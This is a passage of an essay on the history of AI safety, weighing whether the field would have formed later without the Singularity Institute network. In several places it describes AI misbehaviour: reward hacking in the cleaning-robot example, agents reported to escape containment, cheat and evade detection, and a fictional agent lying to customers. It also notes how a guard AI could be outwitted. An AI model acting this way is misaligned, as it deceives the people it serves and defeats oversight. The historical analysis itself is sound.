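The claim "more than anyone else" is much harder to believe. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto set off the rise of deep learning in 2012 without DeepMind's help, and Google had its own deep learning team before it bought the company. The institute may have mattered more through the rivalry that followed. Musk, who owned a small stake in DeepMind, boasted about it to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which helped start the bidding for the company. After losing to Google, Musk helped found a competitor.

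Someone at the institute could have defended the introduction by arguing that others would build AGI anyway, so it was better to have founders who worried about it. That was a reasonable bet in 2010, when DeepMind had almost no rivals and Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful project. But founders who worry about AGI are less useful once they have to race others to build it. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

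## Deep learning researchers and a late route to the field

The people who built deep learning might have taken up AI safety by themselves once their systems became powerful. In 2016 six young researchers published a list of safety problems for people in machine learning, but at least four of them already had ties to the rationalist and effective-altruist network. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in deep learning, changed their minds about AI safety only in 2023, after language models had become capable. Their change of mind is better evidence than the 2016 list of what the profession would have done without the Singularity Institute.

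### Five ways for a cleaning robot to fail

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed accidents, which they defined as harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The last column of the table gives their view of how much research already existed.

| Problem | How the robot might fail | Earlier research |
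|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way | Little |
| Reward hacking | It earns points for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision | Little |
| Scalable oversight | It can seldom ask people what they want to keep, so it throws out a phone with the candy wrappers | Some |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | A good deal |
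| Distributional shift | It cleans an office with harsh chemicals that worked well on factory floors | A good deal |

A designer could take away points for breaking the vase, but an office contains far too many breakable things to list. The designer could instead penalize the robot for any change to the room, but then it would try to stop people from moving the furniture. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. However, doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

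Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. By one standard measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty might even lead the robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

Weld and Etzioni dealt with side effects in 1994 by having people list what a program must not disturb. Amodei and colleagues cited their paper but wanted methods that would work without such a list.

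### The authors and their ties

Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and John Schulman at OpenAI. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano. Amodei had taken part in the 2011 call in which Karnofsky questioned Tallinn. He was also advising Open Philanthropy while he worked at the Chinese company Baidu, before he moved to Google. Open Philanthropy also consulted Olah and Steinhardt when it investigated machine learning. There is no comparable evidence about Schulman or Mané.

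Amodei did not share all of the institute's views. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, he told Wiblin (2017) that he had known the AI safety community's work for a while but found its talk of utility functions too abstract to act on. He also disagreed with people at MIRI who thought disaster was the default outcome. But he thought machine learning researchers had misunderstood AI safety as being about machines rising up against their creators.

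His remedy was to find a problem that exists in today's systems and would still exist in much more powerful ones. He had worked on speech recognition, where a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could do terribly with a British accent. An advanced AI trained in a simulation might similarly break things when it started acting in the real world.

Without the network, Amodei would still have known about the accents and might have written a paper on reliability, though probably a different one. He wrote this paper partly because he was dissatisfied with the existing discussion, and he and his colleagues credited Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute with an earlier version of the side-effects problem.

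### OpenAI's small safety team

Schulman also co-founded OpenAI, which opened as a nonprofit in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) announced that its donors, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel, had committed a total of $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Bengio was an adviser. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous good or damage, but they did not mention a safety team.

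They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The press release that the Future of Life Institute reprinted that day ends the phrase more cautiously, with "as is possible safely" (Conn 2015, *OpenAI Announced*).

Amodei joined OpenAI in the summer of 2016. A year later it had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third researcher due to start within weeks. Amodei told Wiblin that most of his colleagues thought the dangers were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on them yet.

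Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years, more than five times what the foundation had given Russell's center. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he planned to encourage alignment research. The foundation disclosed that its technical advisers Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister. OpenAI had other reasons to exist, but its early safety work was closely tied to the network.

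### Learning from human choices

In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an experiment on tasks where good performance is easy to recognize but hard to score. They replaced the usual score with one that a neural network learned from people's choices.

The agent begins by acting roughly at random. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the predictor, learns to score every moment in a way that fits these choices. The agent then practices getting high scores from the predictor, and this practice produces new clips for the person to compare.

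The predictor adds up the scores in each clip and converts the difference between the totals into the probability that a person will prefer one clip to the other, much as chess ratings predict who will win a game. If one clip totals 2 points and the other totals 1, it predicts that a person will prefer the first about 73 percent of the time. If people choose differently, the predictor adjusts its scores.

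In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those that received the real score. For seven Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results were mixed. In *Q\*bert* the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The most striking result was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. It is unclear how anyone would write a score for a backflip, but the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach the robot to do one in less than an hour.

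When the predictor learned only from comparisons made at the beginning, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The method also works only if people can tell which behavior is better.

Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom and Russell on the danger of machines with the wrong goals, and noted that their own method could be seen as a special case of the game Russell's group had described the year before. OpenAI later used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions, including the model behind ChatGPT, so safety research contributed to the product that changed Bengio's mind.

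### How the leaders of deep learning saw the danger

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. David Krueger, who studied in Bengio's group in Montreal, recalls that all three played down the danger from AI when the press asked about it in the mid-2010s. Other scientists had neglected deep learning for years, and Krueger thinks its leaders did not want to hear that their success might be bad news.

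Russell's statements in 2013 and 2014 did not persuade the researchers around Krueger, who dismissed him as a representative of an older kind of AI. Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI's 2009 panel, compared the worry about AI to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Bengio soon softened his view and came to think that a few people should probably work on the problem, but that other problems were more pressing.

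By 2016 Krueger's colleagues had become polite about his concern about AI. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own research. But Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, who watched four White House meetings on AI that summer, remarked on how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues (Conn 2016, *Transcript*).

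Krueger is a campaigner looking back over ten years, so his memories may be selective. But Bengio has since described his own attitude similarly. In an open letter to researchers at AI companies, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had played down the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe. He could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and fell into "believing what I needed to believe". He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution in time.

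### What changed in 2023

Bengio wrote that he could no longer keep this up once ChatGPT came out. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he had expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. He had also come to believe that digital systems may learn better than brains. Thousands of copies of the same model can each learn from different data and then share what they learned, whereas people teach one another slowly through language.

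Hinton and Bengio both said that progress in AI had changed their minds. Their accounts support the idea that some leading researchers would have become worried around then even if the institute had never existed. LeCun, however, knew the same capable language models and kept his old view.

The support is weaker for Bengio than for Hinton. Bengio had heard the arguments from colleagues for years, so when ChatGPT came out he already knew why a very capable system might be hard to control. Without those colleagues, he might have taken longer to see the danger, although Wiener and Turing had described it long before.

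### Speaking out and building an organization

Since leaving Google in 2023 at age 75, Hinton has mainly given talks and interviews. He said he was too old for detailed technical work. His 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics brought him a larger audience. Like Joy, he used his fame to warn about AI and left the research to others.

Bengio, who is 16 years younger, has also helped others study the danger. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to its second full edition, published in February 2026. The report covers what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. Like Horvitz's hundred-year study, it reviews other people's research, but it treats loss of control as one of the main risks.

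In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a research nonprofit in Montreal. At its launch, LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading AI models were developing dangerous behaviors such as deception and self-preservation. It started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025).

LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. It could also block harmful actions by other AI systems. For example, before an AI agent could delete a company's old files, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the deletion if that chance were too high.

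The idea resembles the "tool" AI that Karnofsky recommended to the Singularity Institute in 2012, and it has a similar difficulty. If the agent understands the company's computers better than its guard does, the guard may approve a plan whose harm it can't foresee. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had produced a formal safety case, an organized argument that its design is safe. LawZero was still developing the system that November, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

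LawZero has grown quickly. In February 2026 it was raising money to expand to more than 200 staff, and the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support it (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). By September it had CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

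The contrast between Hinton and Bengio fits the earlier cases. Both were famous and feared that people would lose control of AI, but Bengio also had a research idea and an organization that could hire people to work on it. Age also explains some of the difference. Hinton, who was 75 and retired, was less likely to start an institute than Bengio, who already ran a large research group.

Bengio also had help that Joy and Rees lacked when they first gave their warnings. LawZero's first donors included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. He also raised money outside the network, from the governments, but more than a year later, when he had a staff and a plan to show them. Hinton, unlike Joy, could leave the technical work to others because many groups were already working on AI safety by 2023.

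### Safety research with other motives

Much of what people now call AI safety research began without any fear of superintelligence. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues found that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network misidentify it. In a famous example from the following year, such a change made a system mistake a panda for a gibbon. Researchers studied these "adversarial examples" to understand how neural networks work and to protect them from attackers.

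Safe exploration had an obvious use in robotics, because a helicopter that learns by trial and error can crash. For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues drew on statistics and econometrics as well as machine learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which DeepMind researchers presented small test games for these and other problems, traced safe exploration to a 2014 survey and distributional shift to a 2009 book, but cited Amodei and colleagues for side effects.

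Preference learning also predated the backflip. In 2010 Eric Brochu and colleagues used people's preferences to help design computer animation. By 2012 Riad Akrour and colleagues were using the same basic method as Christiano's team, though on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as making the method work with deep learning.

Interpretability also had practical uses. Engineers want to know why a system fails, and a patient may want to know why a program recommended surgery. In 2015, Olah was already making pictures of what neural networks had learned, a year before he helped write the list of safety problems.

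So most of these techniques would exist today without the institute, but they might not belong to one field. A security researcher thinks about attackers, a roboticist about crashes and a medical researcher about wrong diagnoses, and each can publish without reading the others. The researchers who followed Weld and Etzioni pursued separate lines of research, though they started from the same paper.

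Companies might have brought the subjects together, because a self-driving car has to handle unfamiliar roads, learn without causing accidents and cope with road signs that people have tampered with. A 2016 workshop at a major machine learning conference was called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", and a field with a similar name could well have formed without the network. That field would have had much less reason to study corrigibility, because the cars on sale in 2016 weren't capable of trying to stop their owners from switching them off.

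Recent AI agents have given companies a reason to study such behavior. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. This is reward hacking, with far more serious consequences than when a robot disables its own vision. Such incidents would probably have led researchers to connect reliability with loss of control even without earlier warnings, but several years later than Amodei and his colleagues did.

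## How much later the field might have formed

Stuart Russell, Shane Legg and Yoshua Bengio might each have started research on controlling AI if the Singularity Institute had never existed. It is harder to say how much later the field would then have formed, because nobody can observe a world without the institute. Some historians refuse to answer such questions, and E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games". But anyone who says that the institute helped start AI safety already implies that the field would otherwise have begun later or turned out differently, so it is better to state that claim and check it.

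### Rules for imagining a different past

*Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) sets out rules for making such claims less arbitrary. The most familiar is to change as little as possible about what happened. Al Gore would have become US president in 2001 if a few ballots in Florida had gone the other way, so a Gore presidency is a good starting point. Whether he would have invaded Iraq is a separate question. The political scientist Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of US intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too.

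The assumptions also have to be consistent with each other. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railroads, and assumed that cars would have helped replace them. Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars could also have built railroads.

Historians should trace each step from the change to its result and keep the chain short. If a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely to follow from the one before, the whole story is only about 11 percent likely.

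Finally, later events may return history to its old course. Many people think a 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku drew the United States deeper into the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said "Pleikus are like streetcars," meaning that another attack would have come along and had the same effect.

In *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2024) thinks that scholars worry too much about whether a counterfactual's starting point is likely, and that tracing what follows from it is harder. But the starting point must be exact. In 1919 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington confirmed Einstein's prediction that gravity bends starlight. Eddington was a Quaker who hoped to reconcile British and German scientists after the war. What would have happened if he had not been a Quaker depends on whether he had some other faith or had lost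 his faith in humanity. A clearer starting point is that clouds hid the stars during his observations.

### Removing Yudkowsky, the institute or Bostrom

The question "What if there had been no Yudkowsky?" is unclear in the same way, but we can consider a smaller, more specific change. Suppose he had never given up his early assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. His institute would have kept trying to build AI, and Jaan Tallinn would not have learned from Yudkowsky's essays that such a machine might kill everyone.

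In this scenario, Nick Bostrom would still have been at Oxford and had his own institute from 2005. He might have published *Superintelligence* a few years later, but Elon Musk and others could still have read it. Losing Tallinn would have mattered more, because his money helped open the Cambridge center and the Future of Life Institute.

We could instead imagine that the institute never existed but Yudkowsky held the same views. He could still have posted his essays, and Tallinn might still have found them. But the institute's donors paid him to think and write full time, and with an ordinary job he would probably have written much less. Demis Hassabis also would not have had the institute's summit as a place to meet Peter Thiel.

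If we also remove Bostrom, hardly anyone is left who worked mainly on the danger from superintelligent machines in the 2000s. No single small event would have prevented both men's work, so this version fits Levy's rule poorly. But it is the most useful version for asking whether the field needed the network, and the estimates below assume it. Some money might still have been available, because Holden Karnofsky would have been looking for neglected problems and Russell could have brought him this one.

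### How often someone else has the same idea

Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently. By 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that such cases suggest a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and a fair number of researchers are paying attention to the problem.

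The idea that people might lose control of intelligent machines is clearly a multiple discovery. Turing, Wiener and Good all described the danger before Yudkowsky was born, and de Garis and Russell raised it before the institute opened. The knowledge needed to state the problem existed by 1960, but almost no researchers paid attention to it until the 2010s.

Merton noticed that people had been rediscovering the importance of multiple discoveries, his own subject, for at least a century and a half without building on one another's work. The idea seemed "condemned to repetition without extension". The early warnings about AI fit that description well. An idea can therefore be almost certain to return and still not lead to a field.

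A list of famous cases also cannot show how often rediscovery happens. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63 percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project is about 2.5 percent. A later study of research on protein structures found a rate of 2.9 percent.

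Clancy uses these figures to estimate what happens when someone drops an idea. If there is a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that another researcher publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. By this estimate, most ideas are less replaceable than the famous cases suggest.

Important ideas seem more likely to be rediscovered. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) analyzed more than 40 million journal articles and found that different researchers make the same breakthroughs independently. Clancy also concludes that rediscovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big. In 2000 few people thought AI safety was such an idea, but by 2023 many did.

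So the yearly chance that someone would start the field must have risen. Suppose, for illustration, that it was 2 percent until 2012 and 20 percent after that. The chance that nobody had started it would be 78 percent at the beginning of 2012, 40 percent by 2015 and 7 percent by 2023. On these numbers, the institute went from very hard to replace in its first decade to fairly easy in its second.

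### Counting the years

The delay depends on when we say the field began and on who would have replaced the network. The table dates the Russell route to 2016, when he opened his center at Berkeley, and the late route to 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. It leaves out the DeepMind route because that one depended most on the institute.

| What counts as the beginning | Delay if Russell starts the field (2016) | Delay on the late route (2023) |
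|---|---|---|
| An organization with paid staff (2000) | 16 years | 23 years |
| A technical agenda (2014) | 2 years | 9 years |
| Work in mainstream machine learning (2016) | 0 years | 7 years |

We do not know whether Russell's route would have survived, and the length of the delay depends on it. Counting from 2014, we get a delay of 2 years if his route survives and 9 years if it does not. If the chance of survival is 0.8, the average delay is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4 years. With a chance of 0.5 it is 5.5 years, and with 0.2 it is 7.6 years. We chose these chances as illustrations, and nobody has measured them. The averages are not forecasts, because this simple model allows only delays of 2 or 9 years.

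The starting date affects the average more than the chance does. Cutting the chance from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 4.2 years, whereas moving the starting date from 2014 to 2000 adds 14. People who agree about Russell may therefore disagree about how much the institute mattered only because they define a field differently.

I find the 2014 row the most informative. The 2000 row dates the start of the field from one young man's salary. The zero in the last row is too optimistic. Many deep learning researchers did not take Russell's warnings seriously, so he could have opened a center in 2016 without interesting them.

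Several of the other figures are probably also too low. The network paid for most of Russell's center, so without it he might have started on time with a few students and opened a center years later. If the field had not formed through his work until 2018, an even chance of that happening would raise the average delay from 5.5 years to 6.5. The 2023 date is when two famous scientists became worried, but Bengio did not found LawZero until 2025, and he did so with some of the network's money.

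On the other hand, the table includes only two replacements. Another professor, or a company that had an embarrassing accident, might have started the field between 2016 and 2023.

### A history in which AI also comes late

The table also assumes that AI would have advanced on the same schedule, which may repeat Fogel's mistake. Without the people who introduced DeepMind to its first investor and helped inspire OpenAI, ChatGPT might not have appeared in November 2022.

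One writer has imagined the whole chain in fiction. In the story, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Sam Altman. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist, and Hinton and Russell never worry about AI. Deep learning still takes off, but more slowly, and nobody talks about general intelligence. In 2021 cloud companies quietly begin selling language models as "text-parrots". They spend little on training the models with human preferences, because they treat harmful output as the customer's problem.

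The first notable failures come in 2025. A telecom company rewards its customer-service agent for closing complaints quickly, so the agent tells customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologizes and buys a new dashboard. A year later, an agent that manages warehouse robots delays repairs until just after each quarter's results. A few laboratories then begin to study how to make a system's goals more reliable, but only because breakdowns are expensive.

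By 2027 companies have discovered that much larger models work much better. The chips for training them are far better than those of the early 2020s, so progress is very fast once it starts. Safety doesn't look urgent until 2028, when AI systems already run much of the economy.

The writer says that a story is not evidence, and this one breaks most of Levy's rules. Removing Yudkowsky does not explain why Russell, who raised the question in 1995, would never worry about it. The story also depends on a long chain of events, including licensing deals that spread the most advanced chip-making technology to several more companies. But it contains a plausible mechanism. If people discover late that larger models work better, they can build very large ones almost at once, leaving safety researchers less time with the weaker models.

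In the leading reply, another commenter expects that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much like ours by 2025. Introductory philosophy classes already introduced students to the idea of thinking machines. Deep Blue's chess victory over the world champion was a major public event, and Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would match people. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions sped things up a little, but without them other founders would have met other investors.

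The commenter guesses that progress in AI would be perhaps "6 months to a year" behind. They give no number for the delay to AI safety, but expect less attention to the possibility of doom and less work on alignment.

The writer answered that people who argue this way assume technology follows a fixed path. Solar power languished for a couple of decades after the 1970s, although the technology was available. The writer also argued that engineers who had never taken general intelligence seriously would treat each failure as a fault to patch, without asking whether their systems had the wrong goals.

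I think the reply is closer to the truth about AI, because Google and several other groups were already working on deep learning and had strong commercial reasons to continue. But the writer makes the stronger case on safety, because Weld and Etzioni's successors did treat failures as separate faults.

### Measuring delay against AI

A delay in safety research matters mainly because it leaves people less time to prepare. If safety research and AI both came ten years later, people would have just as long. The next table therefore compares the start of a technical agenda with the arrival of AI as capable as the first ChatGPT. The figures are in whole years, and the last row uses the dates in the story.

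| | Safety research starts | AI like ChatGPT arrives | Delay to safety research | Years to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 2014 | 2022 | 0 | 8 |
| Russell's route, AI on schedule | 2016 | 2022 | 2 | 6 |
| Late route, AI on schedule | 2023 | 2022 | 9 | −1 |
| Late route, AI a year late | 2024 | 2023 | 10 | −1 |
| The fictional history | 2026 | 2025 | 12 | −1 |

In the last three rows, the delay grows from 9 years to 12, but the time to prepare stays the same because capable AI sets off the late route. If language models had come later, Hinton and Bengio would have become worried later too, so slower progress in AI would not have made up for the lost time.

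People could control ChatGPT, so safety research that started a year after its release would not necessarily be too late. But if safety research starts 10 years late and AI stays 1 year late, people lose 9 years of preparation for any later milestone too. They lose more if AI catches up, as it does in the story.

The research done in those 9 years varied in value. Many of the methods that safety researchers use today need a capable model to test, and nobody had one in 2014. Much of MIRI's research from that period has had little effect on how companies train AI. The years from 2016 were more productive, because researchers were learning how to train systems from human choices and how to look inside neural networks. ChatGPT also used Christiano's preference method, so without the early safety research it might have come later or worked less well.

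### What a different field would have studied

A replacement field would probably have differed in content as well as date. In *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, Zhao discusses the historian Peter Bowler's attempt to imagine biology without Charles Darwin. Bowler thinks theories of evolution would still have appeared in the nineteenth century, but natural selection would have played a much smaller part in them. Bob Richards, another historian, objects that Alfred Russel Wallace or someone like him would have supplied a theory very similar to Darwin's.

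Research communities drift apart when they lose touch. Clancy describes a study which found that during the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent. The two sides also worked on increasingly different topics each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans had hardly touched. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

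MIRI's abstract mathematics, such as its work on machines that reason about themselves, is the part of AI safety most likely to have been missing if the field had formed later. Logicians would have had the necessary theorems, but few would have had a reason to apply them to AI. If the field had grown out of machine learning, its researchers might have spent longer on adversarial examples, software verification and fairness before anyone treated alignment as the central problem.

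Some people in the network also expect that if the field had formed differently, its researchers would have talked less about utility functions, which assign a score to every outcome. That seems right if the founders had come from deep learning, since Amodei saw little value in such talk. It seems less likely if Russell had founded the field, because his robot in the off-switch game also maximizes an expected score. Economists and AI textbooks used utility functions long before the institute did.

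The network's admirers also argue that Yudkowsky tied AI safety to a culture in which people state probabilities, look for their own errors and say unpopular things. They think that without him, talented people would have followed whatever ideas spread most easily and avoided arguments with their allies.

There are good reasons to discount this. Members of most subcultures think they reason unusually well. The network may have attracted careful people without making anyone more careful, and GiveWell had brought its own habits of checking evidence. One critic thought that people in the network who now work for AI companies avoid arguments with their allies.

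The network's culture also had a drawback. One member complained that people in AI safety often would not take newcomers seriously until they had absorbed Bostrom's book and some of Yudkowsky's essays, which made everyone likely to make the same mistakes. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI replied that he had entered the field despite disliking MIRI's approach, though he then learned a lot from people already in it. A field that began in several universities would probably have had more varied assumptions. It might also have been slower to discuss extinction, because doing so could hurt a young academic's career.

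### The network's share of the work

Another argument that little was lost is that academics were already doing much of the useful research for other reasons. Around 2020 one member of the network tried to estimate how much, and put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000. By comparison, a review of AI safety research in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the network.

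He then estimated what share of the academic work would help with advanced AI. The inputs below are invented to show how his method works. Suppose 90,000 academics spend 90 percent of their work on making AI more capable, and a twentieth of that work also makes current systems safer. Another 2 percent of their work is directly about the safety of current systems, which brings the total that helps with current safety to 6.5 percent. If a tenth of that carries over to advanced AI, the academics contribute as much as 585 people working full time.

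Work that helps by accident is presumably worth less than work aimed at the problem, so the estimate counts each unit of academic work as a fifth as useful. This reduces 585 to 117, which is about as much as the whole network.

Other members replied that a fifth was far too generous, because the hardest problems in alignment need people who are trying to solve them. One thought that the network had done about 70 percent of the work by value. With the numbers above, each academic's work would then be worth about 8 percent as much as that of someone in the network, instead of 20 percent. Another commenter would not have been surprised by 2 percent, which would make the academics equivalent to only 12 people. The result depends almost entirely on this percentage, which nobody knows how to measure.

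The evidence from particular cases is mixed. A commenter who installed AI systems in hospitals had to build extra programs to check that each X-ray showed the right part of the body, and thought that every company using machine learning faced similar problems. Companies would have paid for this reliability research even without the network. But the same commenter judged that more than 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions did little to show how the systems work.

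A total can also hide a gap in what researchers study. A safe system may need both the right goal and the ability to pursue it reliably in new situations. If so, thousands of academics working on reliability cannot make up for having nobody work on the goal. Neglecting one would not matter much if the two were alternative ways to solve the same problem.
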